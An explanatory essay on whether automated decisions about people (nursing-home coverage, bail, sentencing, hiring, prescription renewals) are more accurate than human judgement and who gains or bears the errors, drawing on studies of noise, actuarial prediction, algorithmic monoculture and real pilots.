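# Taking people out of decisions: whether automated decisions are better, and who gains from them

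## What it means to take people out of a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about individual people, such as who gets bail, a job interview, a welfare payment or another week in a nursing home. The software may be a short list of fixed rules or a statistical model built from millions of past cases. Strictly, a decision is automated only if it takes effect without a person judging the case. Many systems fall just short of this because an official, manager or doctor signs off on what the software proposes. Defenders argue that software decides better than people do. Critics argue that the organisations that build and use it keep the gains, while the people it decides about bear the consequences of its mistakes.

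Frances Walter's case is ordinary. In 2019 Walter, who was 85 and lived alone in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. A program called nH Predict matched her with similar patients in a database of six million and estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated the case for the health news outlet STAT, found medical notes from that month showing that Walter could not dress or push a walker without help. She used up her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, public insurance for people with little money, to continue her recovery. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision speculative at best and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

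Four parties appear in this case, and they recur wherever software makes decisions about people. The *maker* builds or sells the system; here that was a company called naviHealth. The *operator* uses the system to decide about people, as Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, did. Walter is the *affected person*. The *reviewer* checks or signs the system's output and normally works for the operator. Here the reviewer worked for the maker, because Security Health Plan had hired naviHealth to manage its nursing-home care. Two days before the cut-off, a naviHealth medical director cited the figure of 16.6 days in asserting that Walter no longer met the coverage rules, a conclusion that rested partly on naviHealth's own software. NaviHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage and calls it a guide to the care a patient may need.

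### Prediction, recommendation, decision

That denial depends on whether the number 16.6 was a prediction or a recommendation. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, while a recommendation is advice about what to do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) defines a recommendation as the result of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". Somebody has to choose what should follow from a prediction, and the same prediction can support several choices.

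The prediction in Walter's case was a stay of 16.6 days. Several recommendations could go with it: stop paying on day 17, send a doctor to examine her on day 17, or pay for 25 days because some patients heal more slowly than others like them. The insurer's decision was to end her cover. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) treat execution as a further step, which in Walter's case was when the payments stopped.

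The same prediction can lead to different recommendations, depending on how an insurer weighs harm against cost. A patient sent home early from a nursing home may fall and end up in hospital, as a Connecticut resident did in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. Let *p* be the predicted chance of this, *H* the harm it would do, and *C* the cost of another week in the home, and assume that staying removes the risk. Another week is worth paying for when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. An insurer that counts the harm as twenty times the cost of the week sets its threshold at 5 percent. One that counts it as five times the cost sets it at 20 percent. The first insurer would keep a patient with a predicted risk of 10 percent in the home, and the second would send her home.

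These steps overlap in real products. The report that nH Predict generates includes a target discharge date as well as an estimated length of stay, and a target is partly advice. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which has reviewed many such refusals, told Ross and Herman that insurers treat the figure, supposedly a suggestion, as a hard rule.

People also make value choices before any prediction exists, when they choose what to predict. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how need turns into a predicted cost and merit into a score. In the nursing-home cases, the software forecasts how long a stay will last, while the patient and the insurer are arguing about whether she still needs skilled care. The forecast usually matches the need, but a patient who heals more slowly than predicted still needs skilled care after the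 forecast stay ends.

### In, on and out of the loop

The *decision loop* is the series of steps from information about a case to a decision that takes effect. Albright, who studied the bail recommendations that Kentucky judges began to receive in 2011, places the roles software can play in this loop on a four-point scale. The last column below adds the usual "loop" terms.

| Setting | What the software supplies | What settles the case | Where the person stands |
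|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | Nothing | A person's judgement | The person does all the deciding |
| Prediction shown | A forecast | A person's judgement | In the loop |
| Recommendation shown | A forecast and an advised action | A person's judgement | In the loop |
| Rule decides | The outcome itself | The software's output | Out of the loop, or on it if someone can step in |

The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where sensor readings flow to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects that a decision about a person has no such return path, and that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human does. The phrase is now too common to avoid, so here it means that a person must approve, or can change, each decision before it takes effect.

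Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, split that definition in two. They call a person "in the loop" only if nothing happens until that person acts, which makes the person a gate. If the system runs by default and the person can only stop or alter it, the person is a switch and is "on the loop". A compulsory signature counts as a gate, however routine it has become. A manager who reads last week's log and adjusts the settings is also on the loop in their scheme, but can do nothing about the decisions in the log, so the process was automated for the people those decisions affected.

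The same system can give people a larger role in some decisions than in others. Since January 2026 a pilot programme called WISeR has required patients in six US states to get advance approval for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Private technology companies review the requests. The head of Humata Health, the company responsible for Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of the cases where the clinical data support approval (*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, 2026). An immediate yes leaves little time for anyone to have judged the case, so the software comes close to making the decision itself. No refusal can go through without a person, however, because the programme's rules require a human clinician to review every one, according to Hanson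 (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

An outsider cannot tell from the gate who made a mistake. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal he received cited numbness. Doctors in the programme suspect that the software invents or garbles such details. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of this happening.

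Under these definitions, a person can be part of a decision without contributing anything useful to it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) deliberately include a reviewer who approves everything, because laws so often put people in that position. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process becomes equivalent to an automated one when the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It adds that operators whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that this is happening. A bill in the US Congress is broader, covering any computation that merely "facilitates" a human decision. The table therefore describes formal arrangements, and a system's actual place in it depends on how its reviewers behave.

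Taking people out of a decision means taking them out of the individual case. As Crootof and colleagues point out, people still design the system, choose its data and set the question it is used to answer. In the arithmetic above, somebody chose the value of *H*. The person affected by the decision usually cannot reach these people.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The *outcome claim* is that automated decisions are more accurate, more consistent and fairer than human ones. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi call the reasoning behind it the "Awful Human Argument": people are prejudiced, slow, impulsive and limited to their own experience, whereas software is quick and treats like cases alike. They think this argument is far too optimistic, and they are equally doubtful about the "Better Together Argument", which holds that people and software jointly outperform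 people alone. Testing the first argument means comparing a person who has no algorithm with a rule that decides, while testing the second means comparing that person with one who sees a prediction or a recommendation. Success in one comparison does not imply success in the other.

The *distribution claim* is that makers and operators take the gains from automation, while affected people bear errors that nobody answers for. The claim is partly about money, as when Medicare pays the WISeR companies a share of the savings, and partly about whether anyone has to explain and repair a mistake. Walter's case fits only partly, because a judge did hold the insurer to account, though only after Walter had spent all the money she had.

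Either claim can be true without the other. In an invented example, an insurer rules on 1,000 nursing-home stays a year, and its doctors, working without software, wrongly end 100 of them. The insurer then replaces the doctors with software and saves their salaries.

| | Patients pay for wrongful cut-offs and nobody answers for them | The insurer repays patients promptly and a named official answers for each error |
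|---|---|---|
| **Software wrongly ends 60 stays** | Both claims true: 40 fewer errors, and 60 patients left with the bill | Only the outcome claim true: 40 fewer errors, and the insurer makes good the 60 |
| **Software wrongly ends 140 stays** | Only the distribution claim true: 40 more errors, and 140 patients left with the bill | Neither claim true: 40 more errors, and the insurer makes good all 140 |

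The 60 patients need not be among the original 100. Some may be people whom a doctor would have kept in the home, and the better average does not help them. The claims are logically separate, but they affect each other in practice. If an insurer has to pay for its errors, it has a reason to replace software that makes 140 of them. Otherwise, it can keep using the software for years. This is one reason to take seriously the view in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people, and that assessing the harm means examining the organisation that uses it.

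### Better in what way, and for whom

"Better" usually means more accurate, and accuracy can only be measured by checking the decision against a fact. Whether a defendant committed the crime is such a fact, but Solove and Matsumi argue that the right length of a prison sentence is not, because it depends on what one thinks punishment is for. An accuracy figure also combines errors that hurt different people. Ending a patient's stay too early harms the patient and ending it too late costs the insurer money, but a simple error rate counts the two errors equally.

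Consistency means that equivalent cases get the same answer, so the outcome does not depend on which official handles the case. But Solove and Matsumi note that inconsistency can limit the effect of prejudice, because an applicant rejected by one biased manager may find a fairer one elsewhere, while a biased rule in wide use affects her wherever she applies. Equal treatment is a separate matter and concerns differences between groups, such as racial groups, in decisions or error rates. A rule can treat every case identically and still produce such a difference if one group meets its conditions less often.

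Speed and cost depend heavily on whose time and money are counted. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours each way for injections to treat his back pain. When WISeR began, he arrived to find that he needed prior approval and had to make the trip again, so one injection took ten hours of driving. An operator's accounts will show the payments it avoided but not Curry's second trip.

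People can also lose the chance to be heard. Judith Sullivan, 76, could walk only a few feet after major surgery when UnitedHealthcare, the largest US health insurer, stopped paying for her nursing home. "How could they make a decision like that without ever coming and seeing me?" she asked KFF Health News. Her notice said that a medical director had reviewed the case, but gave no name or specialty. Sullivan lost two appeals, and then a third before a judge. Her objection still holds, because it was about how the insurer made its decision, and an insurer can reach a correct decision without listening to the patient. Ji argues more generally that people subject to a system's judgement should have room to understand and question it.

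Solove and Matsumi's most basic objection is that some of what a human decision provides is not a prediction. An algorithm can estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, but it cannot settle how much weight the sentence should give that estimate relative to the gravity of the offence or the case for mercy. University admissions pose the same difficulty. The most consistent method would consider only grades and test scores, but a good admissions officer sometimes makes an exception for an unusual applicant, and wants a class that is mixed as well as strong.

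A defender of automation can fairly reply that a legislature or agency can set the weights in advance and in public, which is also a human value judgement, and arguably a more open one than a busy judge's. But then nobody judges the particular person's case with the freedom to consider facts the rule left out. More capable software does not remove the disagreement. Even if a system proposed a sensible weight for the risk of reoffending, the question of who had the right to adopt it would remain. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts the question of whether a system should hold power over people at all before the question of how fairly it uses that power.

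## Why a fixed rule can be more consistent than human judges

The oldest argument that automated decisions produce better outcomes is that people who judge the same case often reach different answers, and this variation is itself a source of error. A rule always gives the same answer to the same facts, so even a crude rule can do better than people on average. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote a book about this variation, *Noise*. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, Kahneman (2021) uses a bathroom scale to explain how noise differs from bias. A scale is biased if it reads too high on average, and noisy if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it.

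### How bias and noise add up

The usual measure of overall error is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between each decision and the right answer. It splits exactly into two parts.

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error. Noise is the standard deviation of the decisions, or how far they spread around their own average. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important because it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

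Suppose the right sentence for a crime is 5 years, and four judges would give 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their average is 6, so their bias is 1 year. They deviate from that average by −3, −1, +1 and +3, and the squares of these deviations average 5, which is the noise squared. The judges' errors are −2, 0, +2 and +4, and the squares of those average 6, which equals the bias squared (1) plus the noise squared (5).

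| Who decides | Sentence (right answer: 5 years) | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four judges, at random | 3, 5, 7 or 9 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A rule | Always 6.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| A harsher rule | Always 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The average of all four judges | Always 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule that gives 6.5 years is more biased than the judges but has less than half their error. The rule that gives 8 years is just as consistent but has more error than they do. A noiseless rule has less error than these four judges as long as its bias is below the square root of 6, or just under 2.5 years.

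Squaring the errors gives large ones disproportionate weight and treats a sentence that is too short as equally bad as one that is too long by the same amount. A defendant might count only the extra years served. If four defendants each go before a different judge, together they serve six years more than they should, two for the one who gets 7 years and four for the one who gets 9. The 6.5-year rule eliminates the lenient sentence and spreads the excess evenly, so that each defendant serves a year and a half too long, but the total excess is still six years.

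Courts can also reduce noise without software. In the last row of the table, averaging the four judges' decisions does better than both rules. Courts seldom do this because it takes four judges' time per case, and it works only if the judges do not all make the same mistake.

### How much people vary

An organisation can measure noise by giving the same case to people who do the same job and seeing how much their answers vary. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit. It doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it suits sentencing, where Solove and Matsumi doubt that a right answer exists.

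In a survey by Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (*Sentence Decisionmaking*, 1981), 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by about half that on average. Kahneman told UBS the difference was four years, while Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise* gives three and a half.

Those judges read short descriptions and had nothing at stake, so some of the spread may have been carelessness. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoided this problem by using an exam for future judges in Poland. The 232 candidates each had six and a half hours to sentence the same offender from a court file of more than 100 pages, and their careers depended on the result. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, reports that 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30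 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. The candidates were beginners, and experienced judges might agree more, though the American survey gives little reason to expect it.

Managers tend to underestimate how much expert judgements vary. When Kahneman's team asked 828 executives how much experts judging the same case would differ, the median guess was 10 percent, according to Econlib. At an insurance company whose executives expected about that much, an audit found that underwriters pricing the same risk differed by about 55 percent. Econlib also notes that in many systems most of this variation comes from judges reacting differently to particular defendants, rather than from some judges being harsher overall. A court therefore cannot remove most of the variation by telling its severe judges to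 be more lenient.

Some of this spread may not be error. Two judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment will sentence differently without either being careless. Kahneman defines noise as *unwanted* variation and has in mind organisations whose members are meant to decide the same case the same way. Many judges do not think of a court that way. Federal sentencing guidelines, which date from 1984, became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its old level and that the judges were happier.

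### Simple formulas against experts

Noise alone does not prove that rules are more accurate than experts, since the experts might also know more. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the evidence on which is more accurate in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl compared experts and formulas under narrow conditions. The question had to have a short list of possible answers, both sides had to work from the same information, and the winner was whichever was right more often over many cases.

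The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points in their favour reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his sums with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men he expected to keep to their parole, 86 percent did, compared with 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists. Of the men he expected to violate it, 51 percent did, compared with 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while his method classified every man.

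Recht argues that under Meehl's conditions the formula wins almost by definition. If 30 of 100 prisoners with identical records will reoffend, forecasting a 30 percent risk for each gives a mean squared error of 0.21, the lowest any single number can achieve. If a psychiatrist instead forecasts 10 percent for half of them and 50 percent for the other half, without knowing who is more likely to reoffend, the error rises to 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the square of the noise, the 0.2 by which each forecast differs from the formula's. To beat the formula, the psychiatrist must raise and lower the forecasts for the right prisoners, which takes information that isn't in the record.

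Recht calls the contest between fixed rules and human judges "a rigged game" because once everyone agrees to score by averages, the method built on averages must win, while the person affected cares about one case. But people who do not know which judge they will draw have good reason to care about the average too. The blogger at Conversable Economist would prefer an algorithm to an unknown judge if someone he loved were facing a bail decision.

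Even a formula that is not especially good can predict better than an expert. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied linear models, which multiply each item of information by a weight and add up the results. One way to get the weights is to record an expert's predictions over many cases and find the weights that best reproduce them. The resulting formula is then used in the expert's place. It is built without any data on outcomes, so it contains no information the expert lacks, yet it usually predicts better than the expert. Dawes and others first explained this by saying that the formula applies the expert's general policy without the expert's lapses and moods.

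Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tried random weights, fixing only whether each item should count for or against. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
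| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, or better. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". The experts' way of balancing the evidence added little, and most of the benefit came from counting the right things in the right direction every time.

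People are good at observing the relevant features of a case, but worse at combining them into an overall judgment. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. The formula still relied on the doctors' expertise, because they had identified those features in the biopsies.

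The correlations in the table are still low. A dean told Dawes that a formula whose predictions correlated .4 with students' later ratings was no great advance on an admissions committee's .2, since "Twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16 percent of the variation in those ratings and the committee for 4 percent, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable by any method. That is a sound reason to prefer the formula to the committee, but it doesn't show that either is good enough to decide somebody's future.

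The largest tally of studies comparing formulas with experts, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covers 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula did substantially better in 63 studies and the expert in 8, and they were about equal in the other 65. Other ways of counting reduce the formula's share of clear wins to a third. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Sunstein, quoted by Conversable Economist, says that in the median study formulas were correct 73 percent of the time and clinicians 68 percent. Recht describes a later review of 48 predictions that found much the same pattern, with 10 percent favouring the clinicians.

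In both tallies, the formula often does about as well as human judges and seldom does worse. Equal accuracy is enough reason for an operator to use the formula, because it costs less. But when accuracy is equal, the affected person is as likely to face a mistake as before, and may lose the opportunity to be heard.

These results also assume that the formula is kept up to date. A formula is based on past cases, so its bias grows as the population changes, even though it stays consistent. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, but Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades, although they lose their value within years.

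### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. In his example, a formula predicts with 90 percent confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will correctly predict that he won't go, but the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

In the parole example, such knowledge can make the psychiatrist more accurate than the formula. If the psychiatrist again forecasts a 10 percent chance of reoffending for half the prisoners and 50 percent for the rest, but this time for good reasons, then 5 of the first 50 reoffend and 25 of the other 50. The error falls to 0.17, below the formula's 0.21. The same spread of forecasts does harm when it is noise.

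In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a judge as working from three things: the recorded facts, which the algorithm also has; relevant facts that nobody recorded, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse; and noise, such as tiredness or an irrelevant impression of the defendant's manner. A judge who is free to use the unrecorded facts is also exposed to the noise, and the two look alike from the outside. Meehl argued that if an expert claims to spot exceptions, "we can check up on him actuarially" by counting how often those exceptions turn out to be right.

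In research on bail that Sunstein cites, an algorithm did better than 90 percent of judges, but the best 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked. Some cases do justify overriding a rule, but in that setting only a minority of judges recognised them reliably enough to make up for their own inconsistency. To use this finding, a court would need to know which judges those were, which requires records of outcomes that few courts keep. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence on when overrides help and when they do harm.

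Software can now use more exceptional facts, such as the broken leg, than it could in 1954. Meehl's formulas needed numbers, whereas a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can process a doctor's notes or a caseworker's letter. If somebody wrote down that the leg is broken, the model may take it into account. However, using a language model also brings back some of the noise that a fixed formula removes.

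### When the software is noisy too

In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein called the bail algorithm "not at all noisy". That is true of a formula, which returns the same number for the same inputs. But a language model builds its answer piece by piece and normally picks each piece partly at random, so two runs on the same case can give different answers. Operators can turn off the random choice by setting a control called temperature to zero.

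Turning off a language model's randomness, by setting its temperature to zero, does not always make its answers consistent. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked leading models each of 500 hard questions several times at temperature zero. The questions came from real court cases and included the arguments of both parties. Given the same question, the models sometimes found for one party and sometimes for the other. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab traced a main cause. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. This causes tiny differences in the totals, which can change the model's choice of word. At temperature zero, 1,000 requests for a short account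 of the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. Most differed only in phrasing, but in a closely balanced legal case a small difference may change the result, so the answer an applicant gets could depend on how busy the server was.

He's team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts came out identical, though the model ran more slowly. An operator can therefore get this kind of consistency by accepting a slower model. Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove, because two descriptions of the same case are different inputs. Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues (2025), in *Not Ready for the Bench*, asked models to interpret legal language and found that changing the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. In a benefits office, the wording would depend on which official wrote up the file, so differences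 between officials, which the software was supposed to remove, would still affect decisions.

Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these tests and may be more consistent. An operator can check with a noise audit, which works on software as well as on judges. The operator submits the same case many times, in many wordings, and counts how often each answer comes up. This costs far less than auditing people. If the answers vary, the operator can run each case repeatedly and take the majority answer, as with the four judges. But the majority answer will still reflect any bias the runs share.

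Human variation also enters earlier, through the choices people make in building the system, as Meyer (2024) points out in *Doing AI*. Another team might have made different choices and produced a different rule. Once an operator adopts one version, that team's choices apply to everyone, so what would have been noise between teams becomes bias in the rule.

### One rule, many operators

Consistent errors are tolerable if an affected person can go elsewhere. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 100 out of 1,000 qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, on average one applicant will be rejected by all three. If they use the same software, all three will reject the same 100. Each employer's error rate is 10 percent in both cases, so testing a single employer would not reveal the difference.

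In *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, this ratio is 100. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same individuals, while building on the same underlying model had less consistent effects. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial services that recognise text, speech and images. The services all failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and when one service improved, the improvement rarely extended to inputs that all of them got wrong.

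The operators can lose as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) uses *monoculture* to mean that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. It analyses two employers hiring from one pool, each of which can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either human. If both use the algorithm, whoever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate evaluators, the second employer usually gets its own evaluator's first choice. That candidate can be better than the algorithm's second choice because the two evaluators make different mistakes.

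Two competing employers may both choose the same algorithm even when this leaves them worse off. In an invented example, hires average 64 points of quality when both employers use people. If one switches to the algorithm, its hires rise to 67 and its rival's fall to 61, because the algorithm takes more of the strong candidates first. If both switch, each gets 62. Each employer does better by switching whatever its rival does, so both switch and end up with worse hires than when they began. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen, but it doesn't always. If the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains from sharing it.

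The results change again in a larger market. *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2024), models many employers and many applicants. A shared algorithm still tends to select weaker candidates in this model, but more applicants get the job they most wanted. Applicants whom the algorithm rates highly get offers everywhere and take the best one, while those it underrates lose out.

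Using systems from different makers doesn't always prevent shared mistakes. In a contest that Conversable Economist describes, 160 research teams used the same records of thousands of children to predict how their families would be faring when the children turned 15. None of the teams predicted well, and their entries "were much better at predicting each other than at predicting the truth". Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found shared errors in language models too when they compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one widely used set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different makers. An applicant whom one such system misjudges may therefore gain little by applying to an employer that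 uses another.

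## Tests of automated decisions against human ones

Most of the studies that compared formulas with experts used closed cases, so the results didn't affect the patients or prisoners involved. Decisions are harder to test than predictions because a decision changes what happens next, and researchers often can't see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers and companies have tested automated decisions in bail, medicine, hiring and driving, though in several of the best-known tests a person still made the final decision.

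### Bail

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) worked out what would have happened in New York City if an algorithm had made that choice. They used more than 500,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model on information the judges also had, such as the charge and the defendant's record. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the method builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the mistakes of the ones before it. The model estimates the probability that a defendant, if released, will fail to appear in court. In New York, that risk was the only lawful reason to hold someone in a non-felony case.

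Comparing the model with the judges is difficult because the court can record whether a defendant turns up only if the judge released him. This problem is known as *selective labels*. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, no record can show whether that would have been a mistake. The jailed defendants are also not a random sample. The judge may have jailed a man because he was shouting threats in the courtroom, which his file omits, so he may be a greater risk than released defendants whose files look the same.

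Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this difficulty because some judges are stricter than others and cases are assigned to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of another 100, and 14 miss court. Because of the random assignment, the two groups of 100 should carry about the same risk. To match the stricter judge's release rate, the researchers can have the algorithm pick the 10 it rates riskiest among the 90 the lenient judge released, and count them as jailed. All 10 were actually released, so the researchers can check whether they missed court. If 7 did, the algorithm's 80 releases include 11 people who missed court, compared with the stricter judge's 14.

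This method can only test an algorithm that jails more people than a lenient judge does. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. For those people, the researchers had to estimate outcomes from released defendants with similar records and check how much their results depended on that estimate.

In the resulting simulation, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" is used loosely here to include missed court dates. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the working paper, gives 24.7 percent as the fall in missed court dates and 11.1 percent as the fall in other crime. The judges did worst with the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest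 1 percent, releasing about half of them even though people in this group missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants in general and were rearrested 2.4 times as often.

No court let the algorithm decide, so the figures describe what it could have achieved if everyone had followed it and defendants had behaved as before. The simulation also scores judges mainly on one goal. A judge scores worse for releasing a risky defendant, even if the reason was that the defendant is the only carer for two small children. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested several other goals. In the simulation, violent crime fell as well, and the algorithm kept most of its advantage when Black or Hispanic people could not make up a larger share of those it jailed than of all defendants. The tests could not cover judges' reasons that were missing from the records.

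Few courts use anything like this model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in use in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most courts that use software rely on short points systems descended from Burgess's sums. The usual score for such tools is the probability that they rate a defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend as a greater risk than one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. In a review of six tools for bail decisions, the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

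One of these simpler tools has done worse than a judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation, either to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise to return. The judge made every decision but saw the recommendation only in a random selection of hearings. The researchers knew the tool's recommendation in every case, so they could also assess how it would have done alone. Where the judge demanded bail and the tool would not have, they calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had.

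Even with that allowance, the tool alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court and who would commit a violent crime. It tended to require bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge, although newer models might not.

However, the tool was stricter than the judge. In the 943 hearings where the judge did not see its recommendation, the tool recommended bail in 36 percent and the judge required it in 25 percent. Some of the tool's extra mistakes may come from the threshold officials chose for it, rather than from an inability to tell risky defendants from safe ones. Kleinberg and colleagues removed this difference by comparing the algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate. The two results are compatible, since a model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases might do better than New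 York's judges while a points system with a severe threshold does worse than a judge in Wisconsin. A court would have to test its own software to know how it compares with its judges.

### Prescriptions

Utah is testing automated decisions on real patients and removing the doctor in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Its first medical pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The pilot includes 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

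The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for renewing prescriptions with software. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the software sends each renewal directly to the pharmacy, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only random samples. The decisions are automated from the second phase on, since a patient may already have the pills by the time anyone looks at the case.

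In the first five months, all in phase one, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It passed the other 28 percent to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of these. Out of 1,000 requests, that is about 65 recommended renewals that a doctor would not have approved without more information and about 87 patients whom the software held up unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would spare some of the 87 patients a delay, but could also add to the 65 renewals.

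These figures measure agreement with doctors who worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review. Agreement is also an incomplete measure, because doctors don't always agree with each other. When the first doctor held back a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it and usually accepted the software's recommendation. In 97 percent of cases, at least one doctor accepted the recommendation. This second review could only raise the software's score, because no second doctor re-examined the renewals that the first had approved. A fair comparison would also need a noise audit of doctors working alone on the same requests.

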